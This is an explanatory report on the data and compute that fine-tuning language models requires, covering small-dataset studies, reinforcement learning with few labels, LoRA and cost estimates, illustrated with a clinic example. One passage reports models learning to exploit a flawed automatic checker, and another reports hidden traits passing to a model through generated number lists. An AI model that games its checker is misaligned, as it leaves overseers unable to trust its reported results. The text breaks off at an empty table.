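Training on the whole pool took 394 hours of processor time, compared with 7 for the selected thousand examples, and the resulting model solved only one more AIME problem out of 30. The model trained on the selected thousand solved four more AIME problems than the one trained on a random thousand. On MATH-500, which has many more questions, training on the random thousand produced about three-quarters of the gain from the selected thousand. Much more data can still help, though. A model of the same size that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 examples scored 72.6% on AIME 2024.

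*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported that training on only 817 examples raised a model's AIME 2024 score from 16.5% to 57.1%. The gain looks much larger than the one in *s1* because Ye and colleagues measured a starting score ten points lower for the same model. They averaged 16 attempts at each AIME problem, while the *s1* team normally made one. Training the same model on 100,000 solutions from NuminaMath, an older collection, lowered its score to 6.5%. With the number of problems fixed at 500, replacing the worst solutions with the best ones raised the score by about 15 points, and replacing easy problems with past AIME problems raised it by about 16.

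Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It has the same architecture and number of parameters as the newer model but was pre-trained on weaker mathematical data. After fine-tuning, it reached only 10.0% on AIME 2024. They conclude that a few examples are enough only if pre-training has already supplied the knowledge. The newer model probably also had better fine-tuning before release, so pre-training may not explain the whole difference.

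### Reinforcement learning from one problem

Reinforcement learning can produce a large gain from a single problem and its final answer. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) filled each training batch with 128 copies of one problem, had the model attempt each copy eight times and rewarded correct answers. Training on their best problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as training on 1,209 problems.

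Another problem, about the pressure of wind on a sail, worked about as well, even though its label, 12.8, was imprecise (12.7 is closer). The untrained model could usually do everything except the final cube root. Nearly every problem tested gave a gain of around 30 points. The exceptions were two problems for which the model hardly ever produced the rewarded answer.

Training with one label still took substantial computation. The model made 1,024 attempts per training step, and its MATH-500 score in the sail experiment peaked after 1,860 steps, or about 1.9 million attempts.

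The label also accounted for only part of the gain. Training without the reward, but with a term in the training objective that encourages the model to vary its word choices, still raised accuracy to 65.4%, compared with 74.8% when the reward for the sail problem was included. About 29 of the 39 points therefore required no label. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gain from some problems to the model learning the required answer format. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the sail problem added only 5 points, although the full set of 1,209 problems added even less.

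### Gains that depend on the base model

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested whether labels need to be correct. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and measured the change in its MATH-500 score. Correct labels added 29.1 points, rewarding only wrong answers added 24.1, and rewarding answers at random added 21.4. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with random rewards or rewards for wrong answers. When the team repeated the one-problem method on ten models, it improved the Qwen models but often did not improve the others.

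Shao and colleagues base their explanation on the Qwen model's tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, which it often does even though it can't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code from 65% to over 90%. In a 2026 revision, they trace this increase to a rule in the training algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model. They argue that the limit acts unevenly, so even random rewards strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

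But the shift to code can't account for the whole gain. If accuracy with and without code had each stayed the same, using code every time would have raised the total from 49.4% to 60.9%, which is 11.5 of the 21.4 points gained. Some of the remaining gain could be an artefact of the low starting score that Chandak and colleagues criticised.

Wu and colleagues point to memorised test questions instead. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reached the right answer 53.6% of the time without seeing the rest of the question. Llama 3.1 8B did so 2.4% of the time. Given the same fraction of each problem, the Qwen model could also complete 20% of the AIME 2024 problems word for word, but none from AIME 2025. This casts some doubt on the results of *s1* and *LIMO*, which tested a larger Qwen2.5 model on AIME 2024. But memorisation probably doesn't explain everything,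 since *LIMO*'s training also raised accuracy from 27.3% to 75.4% on problems from a 2024 Chinese competition held shortly before the release of Qwen2.5.

Researchers still disagree about why training with random rewards can help. *Exploration vs Exploitation*, first posted in 2025, proposes a mechanism by which it could help even on tests that a model hasn't seen. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the competing explanations and considers the question open, because the studies used different prompts, models and training settings. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two versions of a model from OLMo's developers changed by different amounts after training on identical attempts with identical random rewards. In all these accounts, the starting model matters a great deal. A result obtained with one label on Qwen is therefore weak evidence of how many labels another model needs,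 or how many are needed for a task that pre-training didn't cover.

### New facts

Suppose the clinic wants to teach its model that Dr Okafor handles diabetes reviews. If the training data repeat the sentence "Dr Okafor handles diabetes reviews" a hundred times, the model can reduce its loss by memorising the wording. It will then complete the sentence correctly but may fail when a patient writes to ask whom to see about diabetes, because the question gives the condition and requires the name. If the fact also appears in a rota, a staff notice and several replies to patients, memorising one sentence is no longer enough, and the model does best by learning the link between the doctor and the condition.

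*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) gives an idea of the amounts. The researchers invented facts and had a language model write 200 to 300 short documents about each person or thing, in styles such as blog posts, advertisements and forum replies. The documents averaged about 20 tokens, or 4,000 to 6,000 tokens for each subject. These amounts are not a measured minimum, because the researchers chose them to imitate the way facts appear in real text. Earlier experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li had suggested that five variations could be enough. A clinic with 40 staff would need 10,000 documents at 250 per person, or about 200,000 tokens, which a language model could write at very little cost.

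A model may also need some knowledge before it can use new facts. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events from after March 2023, which they took as Llama 3 8B's knowledge cutoff. The base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly. After fine-tuning on multi-step question answering, but not on the news, it answered 32% correctly. Someone who trained a model on both the news and question answering, and compared it only with the base model, would wrongly credit the news with part of that improvement.

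### Languages and specialist fields

*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* uses a full set of generated documents in every language it covers. If facts don't carry over well between languages, a clinic that answers patients in English and Somali may have to supply each fact in both.

Skills can carry over more easily. The *LIMO* training set contained no problems in Chinese, but the model's accuracy on Chinese postgraduate entrance examinations rose from 48.2% to 73.4%. The model's developer, Alibaba, is Chinese, so the model had presumably already learned the language well in pre-training. For a language with little text online, the model may first need to learn vocabulary and grammar, normally through continued pre-training on ordinary text before it is given any labelled examples. The figures of 817 worked solutions and 250 short documents per person don't indicate how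 much text that would take.

Specialist fields have a similar problem, because the relevant manuals or guidelines may be too short to train on directly. *SPA* (2026) describes a common remedy, in which a language model rewrites a small collection of documents in many ways and the target model continues pre-training on the much larger synthetic collection.

*Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) compared existing ways of generating synthetic text, using up to 700 million tokens and testing models on QuaLITY, a set of questions about long passages. With every method, adding more text eventually stopped improving results. Generating the text with a 70-billion-parameter model instead of an 8-billion-parameter one did not remove this plateau, though it improved results from synthetic documents by 4.5% on average and results from synthetic questions and answers by only 0.1%.

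*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) had more success with a method in which a model proposes different ways of studying a document and then applies them. Llama 3.1 8B kept improving up to 4 billion generated words, while the gains from paraphrases and synthetic questions levelled off. The researchers applied the method to a much larger body of text, including Wikipedia, so the model had more to learn before it stopped improving. They also had to raise the learning rate thirtyfold and mix in general pre-training data.

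Changing the training procedure can reduce the need for paraphrases. *KItCAT* (2026) corrupts parts of the input while the model learns to predict the text, so the model can't rely on exactly the same words each time. On four collections of documents, every version of the method did better on average than ordinary next-word training. Combining the method with paraphrases worked best.

### Agent tasks

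An agent carries out a task in many steps, such as reading a letter, looking up the patient, checking the rota and drafting a reply. If it gets each step right 95% of the time and any mistake spoils the result, it succeeds at a 20-step task about 36% of the time. Each step therefore has to be very reliable, and the last few percentage points of accuracy usually need the most data.

*CPU-ARC* (2026) trains a smaller model to answer requests that agents repeatedly send to a large one. It starts with a few thousand real requests, which its developers consider too few for reliable fine-tuning. Claude Opus 4.5 then writes about ten variants of each, changing the question or data but keeping the instructions word for word, and answers them all. This produces tens of thousands of examples. Each example covers a single request, so a complete agent that handles several kinds of step would need more.

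Reinforcement learning for agents needs environments instead of demonstrations. An environment consists of a task, the software the agent can use and a way to check the result. SkyRL-SQL, the database model in Zhu and Kang's cost comparison, used about 600 annotated tasks. Database tasks are relatively easy to check because a program can run each query and compare the result with the right answer. Building a realistic copy of a clinic's appointment system would take far more work per task, although one copy could serve many tasks.

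### Making labels cheaper

Selecting good examples can greatly reduce the number needed. In *LIMR* (2025), reinforcement learning on 1,389 selected problems matched or beat training on the full set of 8,523. However, selection often happens after the examples have been labelled. *s1* used Gemini to solve 59,000 questions before discarding 98% of them, and *LIMO* started with tens of millions of problems. Wang and colleagues trained on all 1,209 problems to rank them before training on single ones. These methods save training time more than labelling. The clinic would save labelling only if it chose letters before staff read them, for example by picking those for which the model's predictions are uncertain.

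Synthetic examples are easy to produce in large numbers. *ALMA* (2024) expanded 5,000 prompts into 100 million by repeatedly showing a model a few prompts and asking for another. Because common requests dominated the new prompts, the researchers sorted them into a million groups and drew at most one from each group per round of training. *You probably don't want to fine-tune* (Couch, 2026) warns that generated inputs are much less varied than real ones. Couch notes that many models write about a lighthouse keeper called Elias Thorne when asked for a story. A model asked to invent 1,000 patient letters might produce clear, polite letters with one request each, and a classifier trained on them could fail on a rambling letter with three requests.

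Using a stronger model to write outputs for real inputs avoids that problem but copies the stronger model's mistakes. An automatic grader judged 53.6% of the solutions in the *s1* training set correct. The fine-tuned model still improved, probably because the examples mainly showed it how to work through a problem.

Less visible traits can also pass from one model to another. Willison describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model with a preference for owls generated lists of numbers. A copy of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal. The lists never mentioned owls, so filtering out such mentions wouldn't help. The researchers did not find this effect when the two models came from different base models.

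Automatic checkers can score millions of attempts, but a model trained with a flawed checker may learn to exploit the flaw. If the clinic's checker accepts any answer containing the right folder name, the model can learn to list every folder. *Checking the Checkers* finds that whether this happens depends partly on the starting model, since a model that never happens to exploit the flaw can't learn to do so. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B resisted exploiting such flaws, but Qwen models of similar size exploited them. Staff would still need to read a sample of the answers the checker approved.

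### When a prompt is enough

Couch disputes the usual case for fine-tuning, summarised by Posit (2026), a data-science software company, that leading models can do a task but cost too much, while a small fine-tuned model might do it for less. He estimates that one LoRA run on 1,000 examples with an 8-billion-parameter model costs only a few dollars, and that running the finished model is the expensive part. Renting one top-end chip for a year costs about $44,000, which would buy about 96 billion tokens from Claude Sonnet 5 for the mix of text that a coding agent processes. To break even, the chip would have to handle 182,000 tokens a minute, day and night.

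The clinic is far below that volume. With 500 letters a day and 1,000 tokens per letter, including instructions, it would process about 183 million tokens a year. At the $2 per million input tokens that Couch gives for Sonnet 5, this would cost about $365, plus a few dollars for the one-word answers.

The clinic can't send its letters to an outside provider, so it must run a model on its own hardware anyway. This makes Couch's argument about cost much weaker, because a LoRA adapter adds only tens of megabytes to a model the clinic already has. But the clinic can also prompt that model without fine-tuning it. Adding the sentence "File requests for sick notes under referral" to the prompt could replace dozens of labelled letters. If staff can write down their rules on a page, they should try prompting the model with those rules first and use their labelled letters to test it.

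Newer models also keep reducing the need for fine-tuning. Couch repeatedly gave small models a simple agentic coding task. In late 2025, no model with fewer than 35 billion parameters completed it in any of ten attempts. By April 2026, models with 35 billion and 26 billion parameters each succeeded nine times, and by September one with 8 billion succeeded eight times. A team that had spent those months collecting demonstrations to fine-tune a small model might have done as well by waiting for a newer one.

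Fine-tuning makes more sense than prompting when staff follow conventions they can't easily put into words, when the instructions would be very long, or when there are many inputs to process. Even then, prompting a much stronger model can work better, as it did with GPT-4o in the emergency triage study.

### Typical numbers by kind of task

These figures come from different models and performance targets, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

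| Kind of task | Examples used | Source | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer format | About 100 | Raghavendra and colleagues | Reasoning errors continue to fall with more data |
| General assistant | 1,000 | Zhou and colleagues | People judged style and helpfulness more than accuracy |
| Sorting bank queries | About 150 for half the gain, 2,600 for 90% | Je and Raffel | Estimates from a fitted curve |
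| Competition mathematics, worked solutions | 817 to 1,000 | Ye and colleagues; Muennighoff and colleagues | Large pools to select from, and a base model strong in mathematics |
| Competition mathematics, reinforcement learning | 1 | Wang and colleagues | Over a million attempts, and much smaller gains on Llama |
| Database queries, reinforcement learning | About 600 | Zhu and Kang | Labels cost an estimated $60,000 |
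| New facts | 200 to 300 short documents per subject and language | *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* | A choice by the researchers, not a minimum |
| Repeated agent requests | A few thousand real ones, expanded about tenfold | *CPU-ARC* | Covers single requests, not whole tasks |
| Knowledge from a collection of documents | Up to 700 million synthetic tokens | *Synthetic Mixed Training* | Gains levelled off for every existing method tested |
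| Knowledge from much of Wikipedia | Up to 4 billion generated words | *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* | Needed a higher learning rate and general pre-training data |

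## How much compute and memory fine-tuning needs

Once the clinic has labelled its letters, it needs a machine to train on. The number of FLOP the job requires determines how long a given chip will take, and the memory it requires determines whether it fits on that chip. For supervised fine-tuning, the arithmetic often takes only minutes or hours, and memory is the harder problem.

### Six FLOP per parameter per token

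Almost all of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying lists of numbers by matrices of weights. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a series of experiments by an American company that sells a fine-tuning service, derives the cost for one matrix *W* with *N* rows and *N* columns. For each token, training has three steps:

1. In the forward pass, the program multiplies the input *x* by *W* to get the output. Each of the *N*² weights takes part in one multiplication and one addition.
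2. In the backward pass, the program works out how the error depends on *x*, so that it can pass the error back to the layer before. This takes another *N*² multiplications and additions.
3. The program works out how the error depends on each weight, which tells it how to adjust them. This takes *N*² more.

A multiplication and an addition count as 2 FLOP, so the three steps cost 6 FLOP per weight:

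Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token. In a mixture-of-experts model, they may be only a few percent of the total.

LoRA skips the third step for the frozen weights. It still needs the second, because adapters in earlier layers can learn only if the error reaches them. That leaves about 4 FLOP per parameter, plus a little for the adapters. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a typical adapter adds under 2% of the compute that full fine-tuning needs.

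If the clinic has 3,000 letters of 1,000 tokens each, including instructions, two passes through them come to 6 million tokens. Training its 8-billion-parameter model on these tokens takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10⁶), or about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A data-centre chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second finishes in 12 minutes, or 8 minutes with LoRA. At Couch's rental price of about $5 an hour, 12 minutes costs about $1.

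*RedWhale* (2024), a paper on adapting a Korean language model, gives the theoretical peak of Nvidia's H100 chip as 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The example assumes a sustained speed of about 40% of that, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A badly configured job could run much slower.

Pre-training the same model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about 2.5 million times as much compute as adapting it, and would take 57 years on the chip that adapted it in 12 minutes.

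The six-FLOP rule leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the ones before it. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, each 4,096 numbers wide, attention adds about 2% to the total for a 1,000-token letter and doubles it at around 60,000 tokens.

### What has to fit in memory

Full fine-tuning needs room for much more than the weights. The optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the weights, keeps its own records. The most common one, Adam, stores two running averages for every parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. A typical arrangement uses 16-bit numbers for most of the arithmetic and 32-bit numbers where small errors would build up:

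| Stored for each trained parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Weight used in calculations (16-bit) | 2 |
| Gradient (16-bit) | 2 |
| More precise copy of the weight (32-bit) | 4 |
| Adam's two running averages (32-bit) | 8 |
| Total | 16 |

At 16 bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model needs 128 GB, more than an 80 GB data-centre chip can hold. Keeping everything in 16-bit numbers halves the memory needed but makes training less stable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) appears to assume 16-bit numbers throughout, since its estimate of "560+ GB" for a 70-billion-parameter model works out at 8 bytes per parameter. It recommends at least eight of Nvidia's A100 chips for a model of that size.

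In the same guide, LoRA needs only 145 GB of memory and two chips. The frozen weights take up 140 GB of this, because they need neither gradients nor running averages. Thinking Machines reports that a large adapter (rank 256) for Llama 3.1 8B has 0.70 billion parameters. An adapter's size is proportional to its rank, so a rank-32 adapter has about 88 million parameters and needs 1.4 GB for training. The frozen weights add 16 GB, for a total of 17.4 GB.

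A method called QLoRA stores each frozen weight in 4 bits, which shrinks the weights from 16 GB to about 4 GB. The clinic could then train on an ordinary gaming computer. Storing them in 4 bits saves memory but not FLOP, because the program converts the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying by them.

Training also has to keep the intermediate results of the forward pass in memory until the backward pass uses them. The memory they take grows with the length of the text and the number of examples processed at once, so a chip that easily holds the weights can still run out of memory on long documents. The program can discard most of these results and recalculate them later, but this adds at most one more forward pass, raising the compute for full fine-tuning from 6 to as much as 8 FLOP per parameter.

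### Fine-tuning a trillion parameters

Memory becomes a much larger obstacle with the strongest open-weight models. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) from Cursor, a programming-tools company. Fine-tuning it on the clinic's 6 million tokens would take 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 48 minutes on one chip, which is four times as much compute as the small model needs.

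The memory requirement doesn't shrink in the same way. Different tokens use different experts, so all 1.04 trillion parameters have to be within reach:

| Method | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 1.04 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, 16 bytes each | 128 GB | 1,120 GB | 16,640 GB |
| LoRA, 16-bit frozen weights | 16 GB | 140 GB | 2,080 GB |
| LoRA, 4-bit frozen weights | 4 GB | 35 GB | 520 GB |

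These figures leave out adapters and intermediate results. Even so, full fine-tuning of Kimi K2.5 would fill the memory of 208 chips with 80 GB each. If the chips worked together perfectly, they would finish the clinic's job in 14 seconds. Renting them for an hour would cost over $1,000, but the job would use only $4 of that time. LoRA reduces the number of chips to 26, and storing the model's weights in 4 bits reduces it further to seven.

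The chips also have to exchange data quickly, which takes skill to arrange. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes spreading the experts' weights over many chips while keeping the other weights within smaller groups of chips, often in one rack. Cursor also overlaps the exchanges with calculation so that chips don't sit idle.

A hosted service can spread this cost over many customers. Thinking Machines' service, Tinker, added the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Tinker trains only LoRA adapters, so a server can keep one copy of the original weights in memory and attach a different adapter for each customer. No customer has to rent the whole machine. The clinic can't use such a service because its letters would have to leave the building.

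### LoRA's two small matrices

LoRA replaces each weight matrix *W* with:

*W*′ = *W* + (α / *r*) · *BA*

If *W* has *m* rows and *n* columns, *B* has *m* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *n* columns. The product *BA* has the same shape as *W*, so it can be added to *W*. The rank *r* limits how many independent directions the change can have, and the constant α scales the change.

Training adjusts *r* × (*m* + *n*) numbers instead of *m* × *n*. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank *r* of 32, this is about 262,000 instead of 16.8 million. *A* starts with random values and *B* with zeros, so *BA* is zero and the model behaves as before until training begins. After training, users can add *BA* to *W* permanently or keep *A* and *B* in a small separate file.

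The 2021 paper that introduced LoRA describes adapting OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) reports that training 37.7 million parameters, about 0.02% of the total, gave results comparable to full fine-tuning on the tasks tested.

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines compared full fine-tuning with adapters of ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, searching for the best learning rate in each case. It used one instruction-following dataset and one dataset of worked reasoning. High-rank adapters learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters matched it at first but then fell behind, and they did so sooner at lower ranks.

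Thinking Machines concludes that LoRA matches full fine-tuning if the adapter is large enough to hold the information in the training data and covers all the model's layers, especially the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the parameters. Many earlier experiments had attached adapters only to the attention layers. In the company's tests, attention-only adapters with 0.25 billion parameters did worse than feed-forward adapters with 0.24 billion. LoRA's performance also fell more than full fine-tuning's when the model processed many examples per update, regardless of the adapter's rank.

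For supervised fine-tuning, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* suggests that an adapter should have at least as many parameters as there are tokens in the desired outputs. The clinic's outputs are single categories, perhaps 10,000 tokens in all, while a rank 1 adapter on its model already has about 3 million parameters. Longer outputs require larger adapters. Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, tested a medical note-taking task with about 1,000 output tokens per example. At 30,000 examples, ranks 1 and 4 fell behind full fine-tuning, while rank 8 and above still matched it. For those 30 million tokens, the rule gives rank 11 on Llama 3.1 8B, so the result fits the rule quite well if Baseten's model was of similar size.

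Older comparisons are less favourable to LoRA. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews several. On more than 100 tasks with T5-base, a small language model, LoRA averaged 1.96 points below full fine-tuning. On Llama 2 7B, adapters of ranks 16 and 64 did worse than full fine-tuning on code and mathematics, and rank 256 closed the gap for instruction tuning but not for continued pre-training. The remaining gap would be expected if adapters can hold only a limited amount of new information, since continued pre-training uses far more text. The review also cites a warning that many studies that found no gap had used the same data to choose the best version of a model and to report its score, and that few had checked whether differences could be due to chance.

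LoRA can fall short of full fine-tuning for reasons other than having too few trainable parameters. *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (2026) tested small image-recognition models and gave each method its own best learning rate. Full fine-tuning did better in every repetition, even when LoRA trained several times as many parameters as the original matrices contained. Training a product of two matrices may be harder than training one matrix directly, which is also how Thinking Machines explains LoRA's trouble with large batches. Each result is based on only three repetitions and may not carry over to language models.

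The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning in Thinking Machines' experiments and 33 times in O'Neill and colleagues'. How the best rate changes with rank depends on how the software scales the adapter. With the α / *r* multiplier above and a fixed α, the best rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) used a multiplier that doesn't shrink with rank, and in one common set-up the best rate was inversely proportional to the square root of the rank. Anyone copying a learning rate from a published recipe should therefore copy the scaling too.

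### What happens to the model's other abilities

Two models can perform a new task equally well but differ in what they have forgotten. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, studied this by splitting each weight matrix into directions, ordered by how strongly the matrix acts along them. Full fine-tuning left the strongest directions mostly unchanged. LoRA added "intruder dimensions", strong new directions that resembled none of the originals. In Llama 2 7B, these appeared at LoRA ranks up to at least 256.

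LoRA models usually forgot less than fully fine-tuned ones, even when both were equally accurate on the new task. But at high learning rates, LoRA produced many intruder dimensions and forgot more. To test whether these dimensions caused the forgetting, the team took a Llama 2 model already trained on mathematics and reduced the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix to 30% of its strength. This lowered accuracy by 0.1% and undid a third of the forgetting. Weakening original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse, so the intruder dimensions seem to be a cause.

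A model can lose more and more of its earlier skills when people train it on one task after another. Researchers trained a small RoBERTa model on six tasks in sequence, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. The model lost its earlier skills much faster than a fully fine-tuned copy did. A clinic with several jobs for its model would do better to train a separate adapter for each from the original weights and switch between them.

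Shuttleworth and colleagues presented this work at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, but it first appeared a year before *LoRA Without Regret*, so it isn't a reply. The two sets of findings are compatible because Thinking Machines measured how well models learned a new task, not what they lost. Thinking Machines held α at 32 for every rank, which might have affected forgetting. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that fixing α at 8 led to more forgetting than setting it to twice the rank. Nobody has checked whether the high-rank adapters that matched full fine-tuning also kept the model's other abilities.

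### Why reinforcement learning costs more

Reinforcement learning takes more compute partly because the model has to generate its own attempts, usually several for each problem. Generating a token takes a forward pass, or 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes the usual 6, for a total of 8. Some algorithms also compare the model with a frozen copy of itself, which adds another 2.

Suppose someone trains the clinic's 8-billion-parameter model to reason, with 1,000 updates that each use 64 problems and eight attempts per problem. If each of the 512,000 attempts is 4,000 tokens long, the model generates about 2 billion tokens, and the run takes 8 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2.05 × 10⁹), or about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. This is around 450 times the compute used in the supervised example, but less than 1/5,000 of the compute used to pre-train the model.

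At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second the run would take 91 hours, but generation is unlikely to reach that speed. The model writes each attempt one token at a time, and the chip has to read all the weights from memory for every token. Generating many attempts at once helps, because each read of the weights then serves all of them. If generation even then ran at a tenth of the training speed, the job would take about 300 hours. Generation would take three-quarters of that time, although it uses only a quarter of the FLOP.

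Large projects reduce the waiting by having some chips generate attempts continuously while others train, so the attempts come from slightly outdated weights. Khatri and colleagues got the best results when they let the training chips run up to eight updates ahead of the generating chips. Cursor sends new weights to the generating chips even in the middle of an attempt.

The other reason reinforcement learning needs so much compute is that each attempt provides at most one bit of information, however long it is. Thinking Machines estimates that supervised learning provides about one bit per token, so with thousands of tokens per attempt, reinforcement learning gets roughly a thousand times less information from each token. In the example above, 2 billion tokens provide at most 512,000 bits.

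Most scores carry less than one bit of information. A score carries a full bit if the model solves the problem half the time, but only 0.08 bits if its success rate is 1%. If all the attempts at a problem succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing because there is no difference between them to learn from. Khatri and colleagues therefore left such problems out of each update, and they stopped returning to problems that the model solved at least 90% of the time. Both changes raised the level of performance that training eventually reached.

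Long agent tasks make this worse. In Cursor's training, a single attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and one call to a missing tool hardly affects the final score. When training Composer 2.5, Cursor therefore inserted a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and recorded how the hint changed the model's predictions. It then trained the model to make those predictions without the hint. This gives the model feedback on a particular step instead of one score for the whole attempt.

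Because models learn so little in reinforcement learning, very small adapters are enough. On grade-school and competition mathematics, Thinking Machines found that a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning with Llama 3.1 8B. The competition run provided at most 320,000 bits, about a tenth of the number of parameters in the adapter. Hugging Face repeated some of the experiments for its guide *LoRA Without Regret* and found that a rank-1 adapter on SmolLM3-3B learned at the same pace as full fine-tuning over 500 updates and used much less memory. In *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the number of directions that an adapter effectively used kept falling during reinforcement learning, whereas in supervised fine-tuning a rising number was associated with better results.

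Reinforcement learning doesn't always take this much compute. If the clinic's model outputs just a category, without reasoning, each attempt is only a few tokens long, and most of the compute goes to processing the letter.

### Scaling up reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues' longest run used 100,000 chip-hours on an 8-billion-parameter model, more than 300 times as many as even the slow version of the example above. At $5 per chip-hour, the run would cost $500,000. They fitted their curve to the first 50,000 hours, and it closely predicted the results of the second half. In three repetitions of a shorter run, the fitted ceiling varied by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone halfway through a large compute budget can therefore estimate fairly well how much the other half will improve the model.

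More compute often adds little. With the steepness measured for the best method tested, reaching 95% of the eventual gain takes more than four times as much compute as reaching half of it, and reaching 99% takes about ten times as much.

Training a larger model can be a more efficient use of compute. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with one-sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Raising the length limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens and updating on more problems at once each slowed early progress but raised the performance ceiling. Changing how a fixed number of attempts was split between more problems and more attempts per problem made almost no difference. These results come mainly from mathematics, where checking an answer takes almost no compute.

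### Continued pre-training

Continued pre-training uses the same 6 FLOP per parameter per token as supervised fine-tuning, but usually on far more text. If the clinic had 100,000 archived letters of 500 tokens each, one pass through them would take 100 minutes on the example chip. Teaching a model a language or a large field takes much longer. *RedWhale* reports training a model on 9.7 billion tokens to improve its Korean, which took about 498 hours on a single H100. That would cost about $2,500 at Couch's price. The model was still improving when training stopped.

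*Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) describes a larger job, retraining Qwen3-4B to use a new form of attention. The researchers used 85 billion tokens, with texts of up to 128,000 tokens. By the six-FLOP rule, this took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1,400 chip-hours, not counting any extra compute for attention over such long texts. The same team trained a model less than half the size of Qwen3-4B from scratch on 400 billion tokens, which took more than twice as much compute.

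LoRA saves less when training on billions of new tokens, because that much text can exceed an adapter's capacity. Getting the full benefit of the text may require enough memory for full fine-tuning.

Continued pre-training can make later reinforcement learning more effective. Cursor gave three copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model small, medium and large amounts of further training on code, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each. The copies that predicted code better before reinforcement learning scored higher after it.

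### Bills from a few dollars to many millions

Tinker charges by the token. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) gives a price of $0.44 per million tokens for training Qwen3-8B from July 2026. At that price, the clinic's 6 million tokens would cost $2.64, compared with about $0.67 for eight minutes on a rented chip. This fits Huynh's estimate that, for small models, Tinker costs two to four times as much as renting hardware. He finds it good value for short experiments and for large mixture-of-experts models, which would otherwise require renting many chips. Huynh writes for Beam, which also sells computing time. Training in the reinforcement learning example would cost about $900, plus a separate charge for generating the attempts.

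DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the best-known case of reinforcement learning on top of an existing base model. According to Khatri and colleagues, this stage took 100,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or 3.75% of the compute used for pre-training. Thinking Machines counts 5.3 million attempts in the run, so each took just over a minute of one chip's time. The stage would cost $500,000 at Couch's price, and probably less on these older chips. These figures exclude R1's further training.

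Cursor's Composer models show how much compute a company may choose to use for adaptation. To make Composer 2, Cursor continued pre-training Kimi K2.5, mostly on code, and then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks, updating all the parameters. When eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported the connection, Cursor vice-president Lee Robinson said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the compute. For Composer 2.5, which started from the same weights, Cursor put its own share at 85%, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*.

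Cursor gave shares of compute but no totals. Epoch AI estimated that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If that figure is right and Robinson counted compute the same way, Cursor added about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Composer 2 and about 3.3 × 10²⁵ for Composer 2.5. The Composer 2 figure is 60 million times the clinic's supervised run. It would take 12 million hours on the example chip, or $60 million at Couch's price. The real bill was probably lower, because Cursor used newer B300 chips and 8-bit arithmetic for at least part of the work, which do several times as much computation per hour.

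Even at this scale, Cursor used a platform hosted by another company, Fireworks AI, for reinforcement learning, according to a Moonshot AI statement quoted in Willison (2026). Cursor is now training a larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute.

| Job | Compute | Approximate cost of compute |
|---|---|---|
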